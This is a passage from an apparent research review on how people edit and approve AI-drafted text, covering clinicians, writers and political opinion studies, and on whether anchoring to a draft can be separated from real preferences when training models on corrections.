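The 10% cutoff probably overstates how many drafts the clinicians threw away. Replies below the cutoff still scored 0.58 for overlap with the draft on ROUGE-1, another measure of matching words, compared with 0.16 for replies that began blank. Many replies below the cutoff may have kept a fair amount of the draft. Others may be there because the clinician opened the draft by mistake and deleted it, which Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect happened in some cases.

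The replies written from scratch are not quite independent answers either, because the clinicians had already seen the draft. They also chose when to discard it, presumably when it was least useful, so the low overlap partly reflects poor drafts.

In one example, a patient asked when to send in a stool sample after a norovirus infection, and the draft reply advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The doctor's reply expressed sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, named the planned test and explained what would happen if the result was high. Some of these changes reflect a preference about tone, but others depend on medical judgement or on information the model may not have had. Many of the edits to clinical notes that Jeong and colleagues analysed also depended on such information.

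Clinicians elsewhere also use drafts sparingly. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts in the live trials it covered. In one of those trials, Afshar and colleagues found that clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports low use in real hospitals and a near-universal need for edits before sending.

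Even so, drafts can affect what doctors write. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) gave 52 doctors in California access to drafts at different times and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no access. Access made replies about 18% longer (95% confidence interval 10% to 26%). Doctors could ignore the drafts, so the effect on replies that used one was probably larger.

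The paper's examples suggest where some of the extra length came from. One draft began by saying it was good that the patient's knee had improved, then suggested that an X-ray or physiotherapy might help the elbow. The doctor kept the opening sentence but replaced the advice, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. In another reply, the doctor kept the good wishes for a holiday and a trip to Thailand but rewrote what the draft said about a drug dose. A system that learned from these replies would have good evidence about the doctors' medical advice but only weak evidence about how friendly they like to be.

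Doctors can edit a draft heavily and still miss the mistakes that matter. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Hu and colleagues review, about 7% of AI drafts answering invented questions from cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. We can't tell from the number of edits how many such drafts a busy doctor would fail to correct. To measure that, researchers would need to plant known errors in drafts and count how many remain in the final replies.

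Less experienced editors behaved similarly. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners wrote audio descriptions of videos for blind and partially sighted people. They restructured clips, added missing information and adjusted the timing, but they didn't always correct subtle inaccuracies, and the draft's wording could anchor their later edits.

### Professional writers and AI prose

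If people keep a model's phrases because they don't notice them, professional writers should keep fewer. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, each about 200 words long, by three language models. The writers marked any passage they disliked, rewrote or deleted it, and labelled the problem as one of seven types, such as cliché or unnecessary explanation. They made 8,035 edits, or nearly eight per paragraph.

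Most of the edits were local. Replacements made up 74%, deletions 18% and insertions 8%, and about 70% of the replacements and insertions roughly preserved the meaning. This is partly because the task asked writers to repair particular passages, not to decide whether they would have written the paragraph at all. Someone who would have started the story in a different place had no easy way to show it.

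The writers still left much of the phrasing typical of the models in place. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified grammatical patterns that were much more common in the AI paragraphs than in published writing. Writers edited 54% of phrases like "a mix of pride and", but only 27% of phrases like "the weight of past grievances". They may have found the phrases they left acceptable in context, since published authors use such phrases too, though less often.

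Professionals also disagreed about how much to change. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. They had the same drafts and instructions, so the difference probably reflects their standards or their idea of what an editor should do. A developer who assumes that fewer edits mean greater satisfaction would conclude that the two who made fewer edits liked the drafts more, which may not be true.

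### Why some people depart further from drafts

Expertise, stakes, the quality of the draft and the ease of starting again could all explain why a doctor deletes a draft that another writer would only touch up. The evidence is clearest for quality. Translators changed weaker translations more, and the beginners in the audio description experiment deleted and rewrote more of the worse drafts. Professional writers made an average of 10.2 edits to paragraphs they scored 2 out of 10 and 2.4 edits to those they scored 10. They gave the scores after editing, though, so making many edits may have lowered their opinion of the original.

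However, a draft that gets more editing isn't necessarily closer to what the person would have written. In the formality example, with γ at 0.6, the person lowers a draft at 90 by 16 points, which leaves it 24 points too high. They lower a draft at 60 by only 4 points, but it ends up just 6 points too high.

Expertise seems to affect which changes people make as well as how many. In the sessions Da Silva and colleagues analysed, when people with at least a master's degree knew that an AI had written the abstract they were editing, the share of their edits that restructured the text fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that replaced words or phrases rose by 19. Less educated participants didn't show this pattern. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the change to a stigma against AI writing, but distrust could just as well have led people to restructure more. Whatever the cause, knowing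 that an AI had written the abstract didn't lead experts to abandon its structure.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), which also examined how people edit abstracts, found that writing expertise affected their edits but experience with AI did not. *Product vs. Process* (2025) looked at less skilled writers, analysing 39 compositions that students of English as a foreign language wrote with chatbots. On average, 84% of the text came from the AI, and half of the students edited it in their own words no more than five times. But the students were also working in a second language on a school exercise, so we can't tell from these results how much of the contrast with professional writers comes from skill.

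The evidence is mixed on whether people edit more when the stakes are higher. Baumler and colleagues found that editing reduced similarity to the model's style by 0.039 on tasks where people gave their personal style the highest importance, and by about half as much on other tasks. But the drafts for those other tasks started slightly less similar to the model's style, so both sets of edited texts ended up equally close to it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people edited AI-written paragraphs about their own political opinions only 23% of the time. The doctors' replies suggest that stakes may mainly affect which parts people edit, since doctors have more reason to correct a wrong dose, which can harm a patient, than an unusually cheerful greeting.

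The most obvious difference between the doctors and the letter writers is how easily they could start again. The Dutch clinicians had a button for a blank reply, and the replies they wrote that way had a median length of only 34 words. Replying from scratch took about as long in total as using the draft, so they had little reason to keep a draft they disliked. The letter writers had no such button for the drafts they were editing, and on average they found writing alone somewhat more demanding than editing.

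But the button can't be the whole explanation, because neurologists at the Dutch hospital started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists only 21%, although both had the same button and drafts written to the same instructions. The oncologists may have received questions that a general-purpose draft answers badly, or they may have had a different routine for replying. A hospital could separate the effect of ease from that of draft quality by giving some clinicians a blank page with the draft one click away, and others the draft with a blank page one click away.

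The button also affects what a developer can learn. In the Dutch study, training data limited to replies that began from the draft would leave out 42% of replies, including most of those that drew least on the draft. The remaining corrections would make the drafts look better than the clinicians thought they were. A developer who also stored the replies written from scratch would at least know which drafts the clinicians rejected outright.

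## If people approve a lightly edited draft, is it what they wanted?

No letter writer in Baumler and colleagues' experiment both edited a draft and wrote unassisted for the same task, so nobody could ask the writers which version they preferred. In the studies in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had people do both and then choose between the two versions.

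In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as making Covid-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. The participants edited the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their opinion to someone.

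The paragraph people wrote first is an independent answer. Both paragraphs were finished when people chose between them, so the effort of writing or editing can't explain the choice.

Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They strictly preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and their own to it in 16%. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

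But writers didn't always prefer the drafts they left unchanged. In 37% of cases they liked the AI paragraph no better than their own, yet they edited only 23% of the paragraphs. So in at least 14% of cases, they made no changes to a paragraph they didn't prefer.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The main analysis included the writers' edits and excluded cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph, so it covers AI text that people had approved. The researchers also asked the writers to rate how acceptable they would find various changes, with 50 meaning ambivalent.

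| How the paragraph or its writer seemed | Change with AI (points out of 100) | Writers' acceptance of such a change |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Most writers did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did.

### Warnings and less extreme drafts

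Röttger and colleagues tested whether warning writers that AI could have this effect would change what they did. They recruited 669 new writers and warned most of them, once before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose. Some warnings mentioned unwelcome changes, such as seeming more extreme, some mentioned welcome ones, such as seeming clearer, and some mentioned both. No warning had a detectable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Each group had fewer than 190 writers, so the study could have missed a shift of a few percentage points, but the warnings didn't lead large numbers of people to rewrite or reject the drafts.

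A further study, with 769 writers, changed the drafts instead. Telling the AI model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect, but choosing among several drafts worked better. The researchers used readers' ratings from the main study to train two models. One predicted what position readers would see in an AI paragraph, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict what position readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. The AI then wrote ten versions, and the system chose the one that best matched the writer's predicted strength of opinion, with a heavier penalty for seeming too extreme than for seeming too mild.

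This selection reduced the added extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then strictly preferred the AI paragraph 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9% when the researchers did nothing to reduce the distortion.

The less extreme paragraphs had lost some of the qualities writers liked. AI still made the writing seem clearer and more confident, but these effects were about 27% smaller. It also still made the writer seem more knowledgeable, but that effect was 17% smaller. Paragraphs that readers see as extreme also tend to seem confident and clear to them, so selecting less extreme paragraphs also meant selecting ones that seemed less confident and clear.

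### Approval as a trade-off

These results fit the view that writers had a real preference for clearer text and accepted a slightly exaggerated opinion to get it. They chose between two finished paragraphs, kept choosing the AI version after a warning, and chose it less often once it was less clear. If they had approved whatever the AI produced, making its drafts less clear would not have affected how often they chose them. The largest changes also tended to be the ones writers found most acceptable.

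On this view, the independent paragraph is a poor guide to what someone wants to say, because many people can recognise a good statement of their opinion but can't write one in a few minutes. With AI, writers who had sounded among the least confident seemed about 18 points more confident, while those who had sounded among the most confident seemed only about 3 points more confident. Writers who wanted to persuade people had another reason to choose the AI version. In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further, on a scale of 0 to 100, than paragraphs people had written themselves.

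People can also be satisfied with text they know doesn't sound like them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. About half of the 55 had the chatbot write much of the essay. This group rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a chatbot rated theirs, but was about as satisfied. The letter writers, by contrast, thought their edited drafts sounded as much like them as their own writing did.

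The essays also show that AI does not always make opinions more extreme. Heavy users were 69% more likely than people without a chatbot to take a neutral position. In the political study, the AI worked from the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, while some of the essay writers just asked for an essay and may have received a balanced one. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, so those with no firm opinion may also have relied on it more.

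The trade-off view doesn't easily explain why people edited so little. Knowingly accepting a drawback makes sense when it is hard to remove, but someone who wants the clarity without the exaggeration can often just soften a word or two, such as changing "must" to "should", and keep the rest. Perhaps the writers couldn't tell which words made the paragraph seem extreme, but then they weren't knowingly accepting those words.

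The writers' stated reasons don't fit the evidence well either. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. If the AI paragraphs had reflected the writers' opinions better, the impressions should have been more accurate.

### Approving what goes unnoticed

The opposing view is that people approve changes they don't notice. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so someone who had opposed government surveillance of email might now appear to support it. Participants then explained some of their answers. They missed more than half of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of the view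 they had just given. Even when their original answer was at either end of the scale, they missed about a third.

Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it also occurs with political opinions and AI output. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that Swedish voters detected no more than 22% of the changes to their answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a similar test in which 50 people compared pairs of AI responses, as hired annotators do. The researchers swapped four of each person's choices, and 39 people noticed none of the swaps.

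If people can miss a complete reversal of their opinion, they can easily miss a 4.5-point increase in how extreme it seems. Such a change may involve only a few words. In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. An AI model asked only to correct the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A student checking for mistakes might well accept the new sentence.

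On this view, approval shows only that a draft is acceptable. The political writers were told to edit until the paragraph reflected their opinion, and many different paragraphs could have done that. Their final choice then showed which of two paragraphs they liked better. It didn't show that they would have chosen that one over a milder paragraph that was just as clear, because nobody offered them one.

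Röttger and colleagues think ignorance is unlikely to explain the approvals, because the warnings had no effect. But the warnings described only what AI tends to do, not what it had done to the paragraph on the screen. The researchers measured the added extremity by averaging many readers' ratings, while each writer had only their own impression. A better test would be to tell writers how readers had interpreted their paragraph.

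Choice blindness is also an imperfect comparison. People in those experiments thought they were looking at their own answers, while the political writers knew an AI had written the paragraph and were asked to check it. People can miss a change and still hold their original preference. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Unlike in Sweden, the alterations didn't change how people intended to vote.

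Failing to notice the exaggeration also can't explain why writers chose the AI paragraph in the first place, or why they chose it less often when it was less clear. Most likely, they noticed and wanted the clarity but mostly missed the exaggeration that came with it. Their approval is therefore good evidence that they wanted clarity, but weak evidence of how strongly they hold the opinion. A developer who trained a model on their choices would reward both clarity and exaggeration.

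### When the assistant changes the opinion

Both explanations assume that the writer's opinion stayed the same. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant could change writers' opinions. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was either good or bad.

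People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue for its side in their sentences, an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. Their opinions, surveyed afterwards, differed less. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

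The shift in people's stated attitudes was less than half the shift in their writing. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers measured each one, but people probably also wrote things they didn't fully believe. Convenience seems to be one reason, because the assistant had more influence on the posts of people who finished quickly. But it still clearly influenced people who spent four to six minutes writing.

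Only 30% of the people whose opinion the assistant contradicted noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. At the end, everyone also reported what they had believed before the discussion. Because people had been assigned to groups at random, the groups' answers should have been similar on average, but the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A developer therefore can't get an answer free of the assistant's influence just by asking people afterwards what they originally thought.

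A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found a similar effect with other topics, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The study involved 2,582 people, and attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (PsyPost, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested text, so a record of accepted suggestions would miss part of the assistant's influence.

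The Transmitter reports that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards removed the shift. This suggests the effect doesn't depend on people being unaware of the assistant's bias. How long such changes last is still unknown. A debriefing tests only whether information reverses the change, and Jakesch and colleagues didn't measure attitudes again later, though they thought the changes in their experiment were probably temporary.

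### How suggestions become the writer's own ideas

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how these changes come about. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a one-sided assistant, replaying each person's writing during the interview. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

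Writers usually start by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, a suggestion often appeared before participants had finished thinking, and they asked themselves whether they agreed with it. If they did, they often accepted it and added examples from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". One participant said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

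The same pattern appeared in the larger set of sessions. After someone saw a suggestion about a topic, the odds that their post mentioned it were about four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. For a topic that otherwise had a 20% chance of coming up, that would mean chances of about 50% and 29%.

Some of this association may exist because people's writing shaped the suggestions, since the assistant continued what they had already written. Someone who began a sentence about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to a favourable or critical assistant, and those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected around the world, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying.

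Reactive writing makes it harder to learn about people even from the passages they write themselves. A writer may tell a story about a friend's experience of online bullying only because the assistant raised the subject. The story may well be true, but it would then be weaker evidence of what the writer cares about than it appears. Even rejected suggestions influenced what people wrote, since some responded with a counterargument.

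The participants still felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One noticed in the replay that the text had moved away from a neutral position, but she or he was content with that. These experiments used deliberately one-sided assistants, so an ordinary assistant may shift opinions less. But any assistant can suggest only some ideas, and people can't approve or reject the ones it leaves out.

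### Three standards for what a person wanted

Whether people wanted the draft they approved depends partly on what "wanted" means. The studies of political paragraphs and social media posts support at least three standards for judging this, each of which can mislead.

| Standard | How to observe it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answer | The person answers before seeing a draft | It is limited by the person's time, skill and memory |
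| Approved answer | The person accepts a draft, with or without edits | The person may miss changes, and can judge only what is on offer |
| Answer endorsed later with full information | The person reconsiders after learning what the draft changed and seeing alternatives | The draft may already have changed the person's opinion |

Suppose Tom thinks the council should close the high street to cars. His own paragraph is clumsy, and readers rate it 60 on a scale of how extreme an opinion seems. The AI's version is much clearer, but readers rate it 65. Tom approves it. A week later, a friend tells him that readers found the AI's version more extreme and shows him another that is just as clear but rated 60, which he prefers.

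Tom's independent answer conveyed how strongly he held his opinion, and his approved answer had the clarity he wanted, but neither did both. The acceptance ratings from the political study suggest that many writers would choose as Tom did, although its participants were answering general questions, not comparing actual paragraphs. The study of less extreme drafts also suggests that the version Tom prefers would be hard to produce, because its selected paragraphs lost some clarity.

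His case is harder if the draft gave him a new reason. Perhaps he read in it that closing the street would make the walk to school safer for children, and he now thinks 65 is about right. If he knows that the draft persuaded him and still finds the reason convincing, he has learned something. A developer who treated his first paragraph as his true opinion would be ignoring what he learned.

But if he had read a different draft, one about older people's need to park near the shops, he might have ended up just as firmly at 40. If he forms his opinion partly while writing, as psychologists who study constructed preferences would expect, even a later endorsement may depend on which draft he saw. To be fully informed, he would then also need to see the arguments his draft left out. After considering both reasons, he might settle on one position or still end up wherever he started.

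The political study measured people's independent answers and the answers they approved, but not whether they still endorsed the approved answers later, once they knew what had changed. The closest it came was giving people general warnings, without showing them what had changed in their own paragraphs or giving them time to reconsider. In the interviews about the social media posts, people did see how their own text had developed, but only minutes after they wrote it.

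Which standard matters most depends on what the answer is for. If Tom is sending the paragraph to the council, his approval is a good enough reason to send it, because he has read it and is willing to put his name to it. If an assistant is recording his political views, it should give more weight to what he wrote before he saw the draft. Otherwise it will record an opinion 5 points more extreme than the one he first expressed, and may start his next draft from there.

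## How can a real preference be told apart from the pull of the starting point?

Few people write their own version before an assistant shows them a draft, so a developer usually has only the proposal and the correction. In the formality example these are 90 and 74. Rearranging the formula for γ gives the preferred value that each possible pull would imply:

preferred value = (correction − γ × proposal) ÷ (1 − γ)

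| Anchoring weight γ | Preferred value if 90 becomes 74 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74 |
| 1/3 | 66 |
| 0.6 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

All four rows fit the log perfectly. A thousand more corrections of proposals at 90 would give a more precise estimate of the average correction, but all four rows would fit those corrections too.

### What behaviour alone can't settle

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a more general version of this problem exists. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and the planner, which contains all of the person's biases, turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees the behaviour and tries to work out the reward function.

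Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is very short because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. The theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person values nothing and would act the same way whatever they valued. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they did at every moment. For any sensible explanation, there is also an about equally simple one in which the person wants the opposite and always works against their own wishes. Someone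 who corrects 90 to 74 might then want to be as far from 50 as possible but correct in the wrong direction.

The first theorem is certain, but the results about simplicity depend on measuring it in a "reasonable" programming language. The claim that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples such as anchoring. A full account of someone's biases would need a lot of information to specify how strongly an irrelevant number sways them for each product.

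Preferences may still be knowable, since people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong, which they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. A common one in machine learning is that people usually choose what they value most but make random errors. That would not help with a steady pull, because a system that treats every departure from the preference as random would settle on 74. A developer could instead assume that people follow the formula for γ, but this works only if the formula is roughly right.

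It can also help to know how someone reached a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is acting as if his hand is stronger. She may be trying to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. She was probably after the money if she decided by looking at her cards, but she probably expected to lose if she relied on Bob's confidence. A writing assistant could record whether Tom deleted the apology and then put it back, which would at least show that he had thought about it. But the developer would still need assumptions to interpret his edits.

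### Varying the proposal at random

A developer can learn more by giving the same task to two groups of people, chosen at random, with different proposals. Suppose one group receives a draft at 90 and corrects it to 74 on average, while the other receives a draft at 10 and corrects it to 26. Then

γ = (74 − 26) ÷ (90 − 10) = 48 ÷ 80 = 0.6

preferred value = (74 − 0.6 × 90) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 50

This doesn't get around the theorem, because the calculation relies on assumptions. The groups must have had the same preferences on average before they saw a draft, which random assignment makes likely. The draft must also leave those preferences unchanged, and must pull answers toward it by the same share of the distance whether it starts above or below what people want. People who enjoy agreeing with whatever the system proposes could produce the same figures, and then 50 would not describe what they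 want.

The random assignment matters because an ordinary log can be very misleading, even when it contains many different proposals. Suppose one user prefers 30, another prefers 70, and neither is pulled toward the starting point. A system that has learned their tastes proposes 30 to the first and 70 to the second, and both leave the draft alone. The proposals are 40 points apart and so are the corrections, so the formula gives a γ of 1. The developer would conclude that users accept any proposal, even though the system had learned what they like.

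If the pull is stronger from one side, testing only two drafts will give a wrong estimate of the preference, and the results won't reveal the error. Suppose people prefer a formality of 50, and the pull γ is 0.6 for drafts that are too formal and 0.3 for drafts that are too casual. They correct 90 to 74 and 10 to 38, from which the formula gives a γ of 0.45 and a preferred value of 61. A third group given a draft at 50 would reveal the error, because they would leave it at 50 when the formula predicts 56.

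Differences between people can also distort the result. Suppose half of each group prefers 70 and feels no pull, while the other half prefers 30 and has a γ of 0.8. The average preference is 50, but the average corrections are 74 and 42, which imply a γ of 0.4 and a preferred value of 63. People who are easily pulled reveal less of their own preference, so they count for less in the calculation. The developer can't easily adjust for this, since measures of how susceptible each person is to anchoring are unreliable.

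### The same problem in environmental valuation

Economists have dealt with a similar problem when putting a value on things that nobody sells, such as clean air. In a "contingent valuation" survey, they ask people whether they would pay a stated price. People who say yes are then asked about a higher price, and people who say no about a lower one. Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, modelled how the first price could influence the second answer:

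value at the second question = (1 − γ) × value at the first question + γ × first price

This is the formula for γ with a price in place of a proposal. Suppose Maya would pay at most $40 to clean up a lake, and the survey first asks about $100. She says no. With a γ of 0.36, the value she has in mind rises to $61.60, so she then says yes to $50, which she would have refused if the survey had asked about it first.

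Herriges and Shogren estimated a γ of 0.36 for recreational visitors in a survey in Iowa and found no effect among local residents. Their model assumes that the first price affects only the second answer, that everyone has the same γ, and that a price pulls by the same share whether it is too high or too low. The first assumption doesn't suit corrections, because people see the draft before they answer anything. Alberini, Veronesi and Cooper (2005), in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*, describe later versions of the model that relax some of these assumptions, including one that allows for an effect on the first answer too.

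In Herriges and Shogren's simulations, ignoring the pull of the starting price still gave the right average value, but it underestimated how much people differed. Alberini and colleagues point out that the average was right because the starting prices averaged about the same as people's true values, which were spread evenly around their mean. Likewise, averaging corrections over varied drafts gives people's real preference only if the drafts centre on it. Formality corrections of 74 and 26 average 50 only because the drafts, at 90 and 10, are equally far from the preferred 50. If people preferred 60, they would correct the same drafts to 78 and 30, which average 54.

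Alberini and colleagues also used simulations to check a common test for anchoring, which looks for differences between people who received different starting prices. The test often missed real anchoring, and it tended to find anchoring where there was none if the researchers had assumed the wrong distribution of values. They conclude that surveys of this kind can't reliably separate anchoring from errors in the statistical model, partly because a yes or no shows only whether someone's value is above or below a price. Logs of accepted and rejected labels have the same weakness.

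People may also have a general tendency to say yes. *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation* (Chien, Huang and Shaw, 2005) allowed for this in a survey about air quality in Taiwan and still found strong anchoring, but no clear tendency to say yes.

Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, avoided some of these problems by asking people for an exact figure at the end. They surveyed 1,494 people in Spain about how much of their monthly consumption they would give up for perfect health. They first asked about 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random, then about a higher or lower figure depending on the answer, and finally let people name their own. The first figure had a weight of about 0.3 to 0.4 in the final answers.

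Their results also show the danger of basing proposals on earlier answers. People who valued health highly had said yes to the first question and therefore saw a higher second figure. A simple analysis that ignored this gave the second figure a weight of 0.47 and the first almost none. After Burone and Leitner adjusted for it, the first figure had a weight of 0.34 and the second had a weight of 0.10, which could easily have been zero. The adjustment relies on debatable assumptions, for example that using a phone instead of a laptop affected people's yes-or-no answers but not the value they put on health.

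Burone and Leitner estimated what each person would have said after each of three starting figures. They did not subtract the pull to find a "true" value because they doubt that there is a value independent of how the question is asked. One of their methods ranks one person as better off than another only if the ranking holds for all three figures. A developer could be similarly cautious. If people want more formal emails for their manager than for colleagues whichever draft they start from, the system can learn that difference without the developer having to decide how formal each email should be.

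### Repeating the correction

Researchers can also study the pull by using each correction as the next proposal. If the preference stays at 50 and γ is 0.6, the distance from 50 shrinks to 60% of its previous size in each round, so drafts that start at 90 and 10 both converge to 50.

The result is different if the draft also changes the person's preference. Suppose that after each correction, the person's preference moves a fraction λ (lambda) of the way toward the proposal they have just corrected, and that λ is 0.1. In the first round, the person still corrects 90 to 74, but their preference rises from 50 to 54. In the next round, they correct 74 to 66, and their preference rises to 56.

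| Round | Fixed preference, start at 90 | Fixed preference, start at 10 | Moving preference, start at 90 | Moving preference, start at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 26 | 74 | 26 |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 66 | 34 |
| 3 | 59 | 41 | 62 | 38 |
| 4 | 55 | 45 | 60 | 40 |
| Eventually | 50 | 50 | 58 | 42 |

The gap between the proposal and the preference now shrinks for two reasons, because the correction moves towards the preference and the preference moves towards the proposal. After each round, a share γ − λ of the gap remains, which is half in this case. Adding up all the movements in the preference gives

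final difference = initial difference × λ ÷ (1 − γ + λ)

or 80 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points. The first round looks the same whether or not the preference moves, so an experiment with one correction per person can't separate the two cases. After two rounds they differ by less than 2 points, which ordinary variation in people's answers could easily hide.

A lasting difference also doesn't prove that preferences changed. In the earlier example, people who accepted anything from 40 to 60 stopped at a different edge of that range depending on the draft, although their preference never changed. The sequence of corrections can help distinguish the two cases, because these people stop abruptly after one round, while a changing preference produces smaller and smaller corrections. But someone who remembers returning 74 last time and does so again to be consistent would also stop abruptly. To find out what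 that person wants, the developer would need to ask for an answer without showing a draft.

### Using people as a sampling process

Psychologists already run experiments in which each answer becomes the next starting point, usually to find out how people picture something, such as the colour of lavender. In 2008, Sanborn and Griffiths introduced a version based on choices. A person sees two colours and picks the one that better matches the word. A computer then keeps the chosen colour and randomly alters a copy of it to create the next alternative. The theory assumes that a colour that fits twice as well is chosen two times in three, a rule closely related to Misra and colleagues' balance equation. If people follow this rule, the chosen colours eventually appear in proportion to how well they fit, wherever the sequence began.

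In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues replaced the choice with a slider. The person adjusts one feature, such as hue, while the others stay fixed, and the result becomes the starting point for adjusting the next feature. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) states the main assumption: the chance of choosing each slider position depends only on the fixed features and what the person is trying to match. The theory therefore assumes that the current value of the feature being adjusted doesn't act as an anchor. If it did, and the pull were constant, a sequence with a single feature would still centre on the right value, but more slowly.

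Harrison and colleagues started sequences for eight words, including "lavender" and "chocolate", from random colours. Each sequence had 30 steps, with a different person at each step. Other people then rated how well the colours matched the words, and they rated the colours from the slider clearly higher than those from the choices. When the computer made only small alterations, sequences of choices often failed to get near the right colour in 30 steps. Two sequences can therefore stay far apart because they have moved too slowly.

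Results from different starting points can also stay apart because a person can like more than one kind of answer. When Harrison and colleagues asked people to make three-note chords as pleasant as possible, the results clustered around several different chords. Similarly, someone might like both formal and chatty emails but dislike anything in between. Drafts at 90 and 10 could then lead to very different emails without changing what the person likes.

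Comparing corrections made by a series of new people with corrections made by one person could help to detect changed preferences. Suppose everyone starts with a preference of 50, and the first drafts are at 90 and 10. If a new person makes each correction, changes in preference can't build up, and both drafts end at 50. If the same person makes all the corrections, the changes do build up, and the drafts end at 58 and 42. Harrison and colleagues ran both versions with recordings of speech, which people adjusted to sound angry, happy or sad. The results were similar, and they concluded that memory of earlier rounds was not a serious problem. But every sequence began with the same unaltered recording, because random starting points often sounded unrealistic, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who started from different points would have ended in different places.

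The method also needs many people. When Harrison and colleagues averaged ten people's answers at each step, the colours improved, but the experiment took 312 participants for eight words. A company could use the method to choose its assistant's default tone, but few users would correct the same email ten times.

### Which test rules out which explanation?

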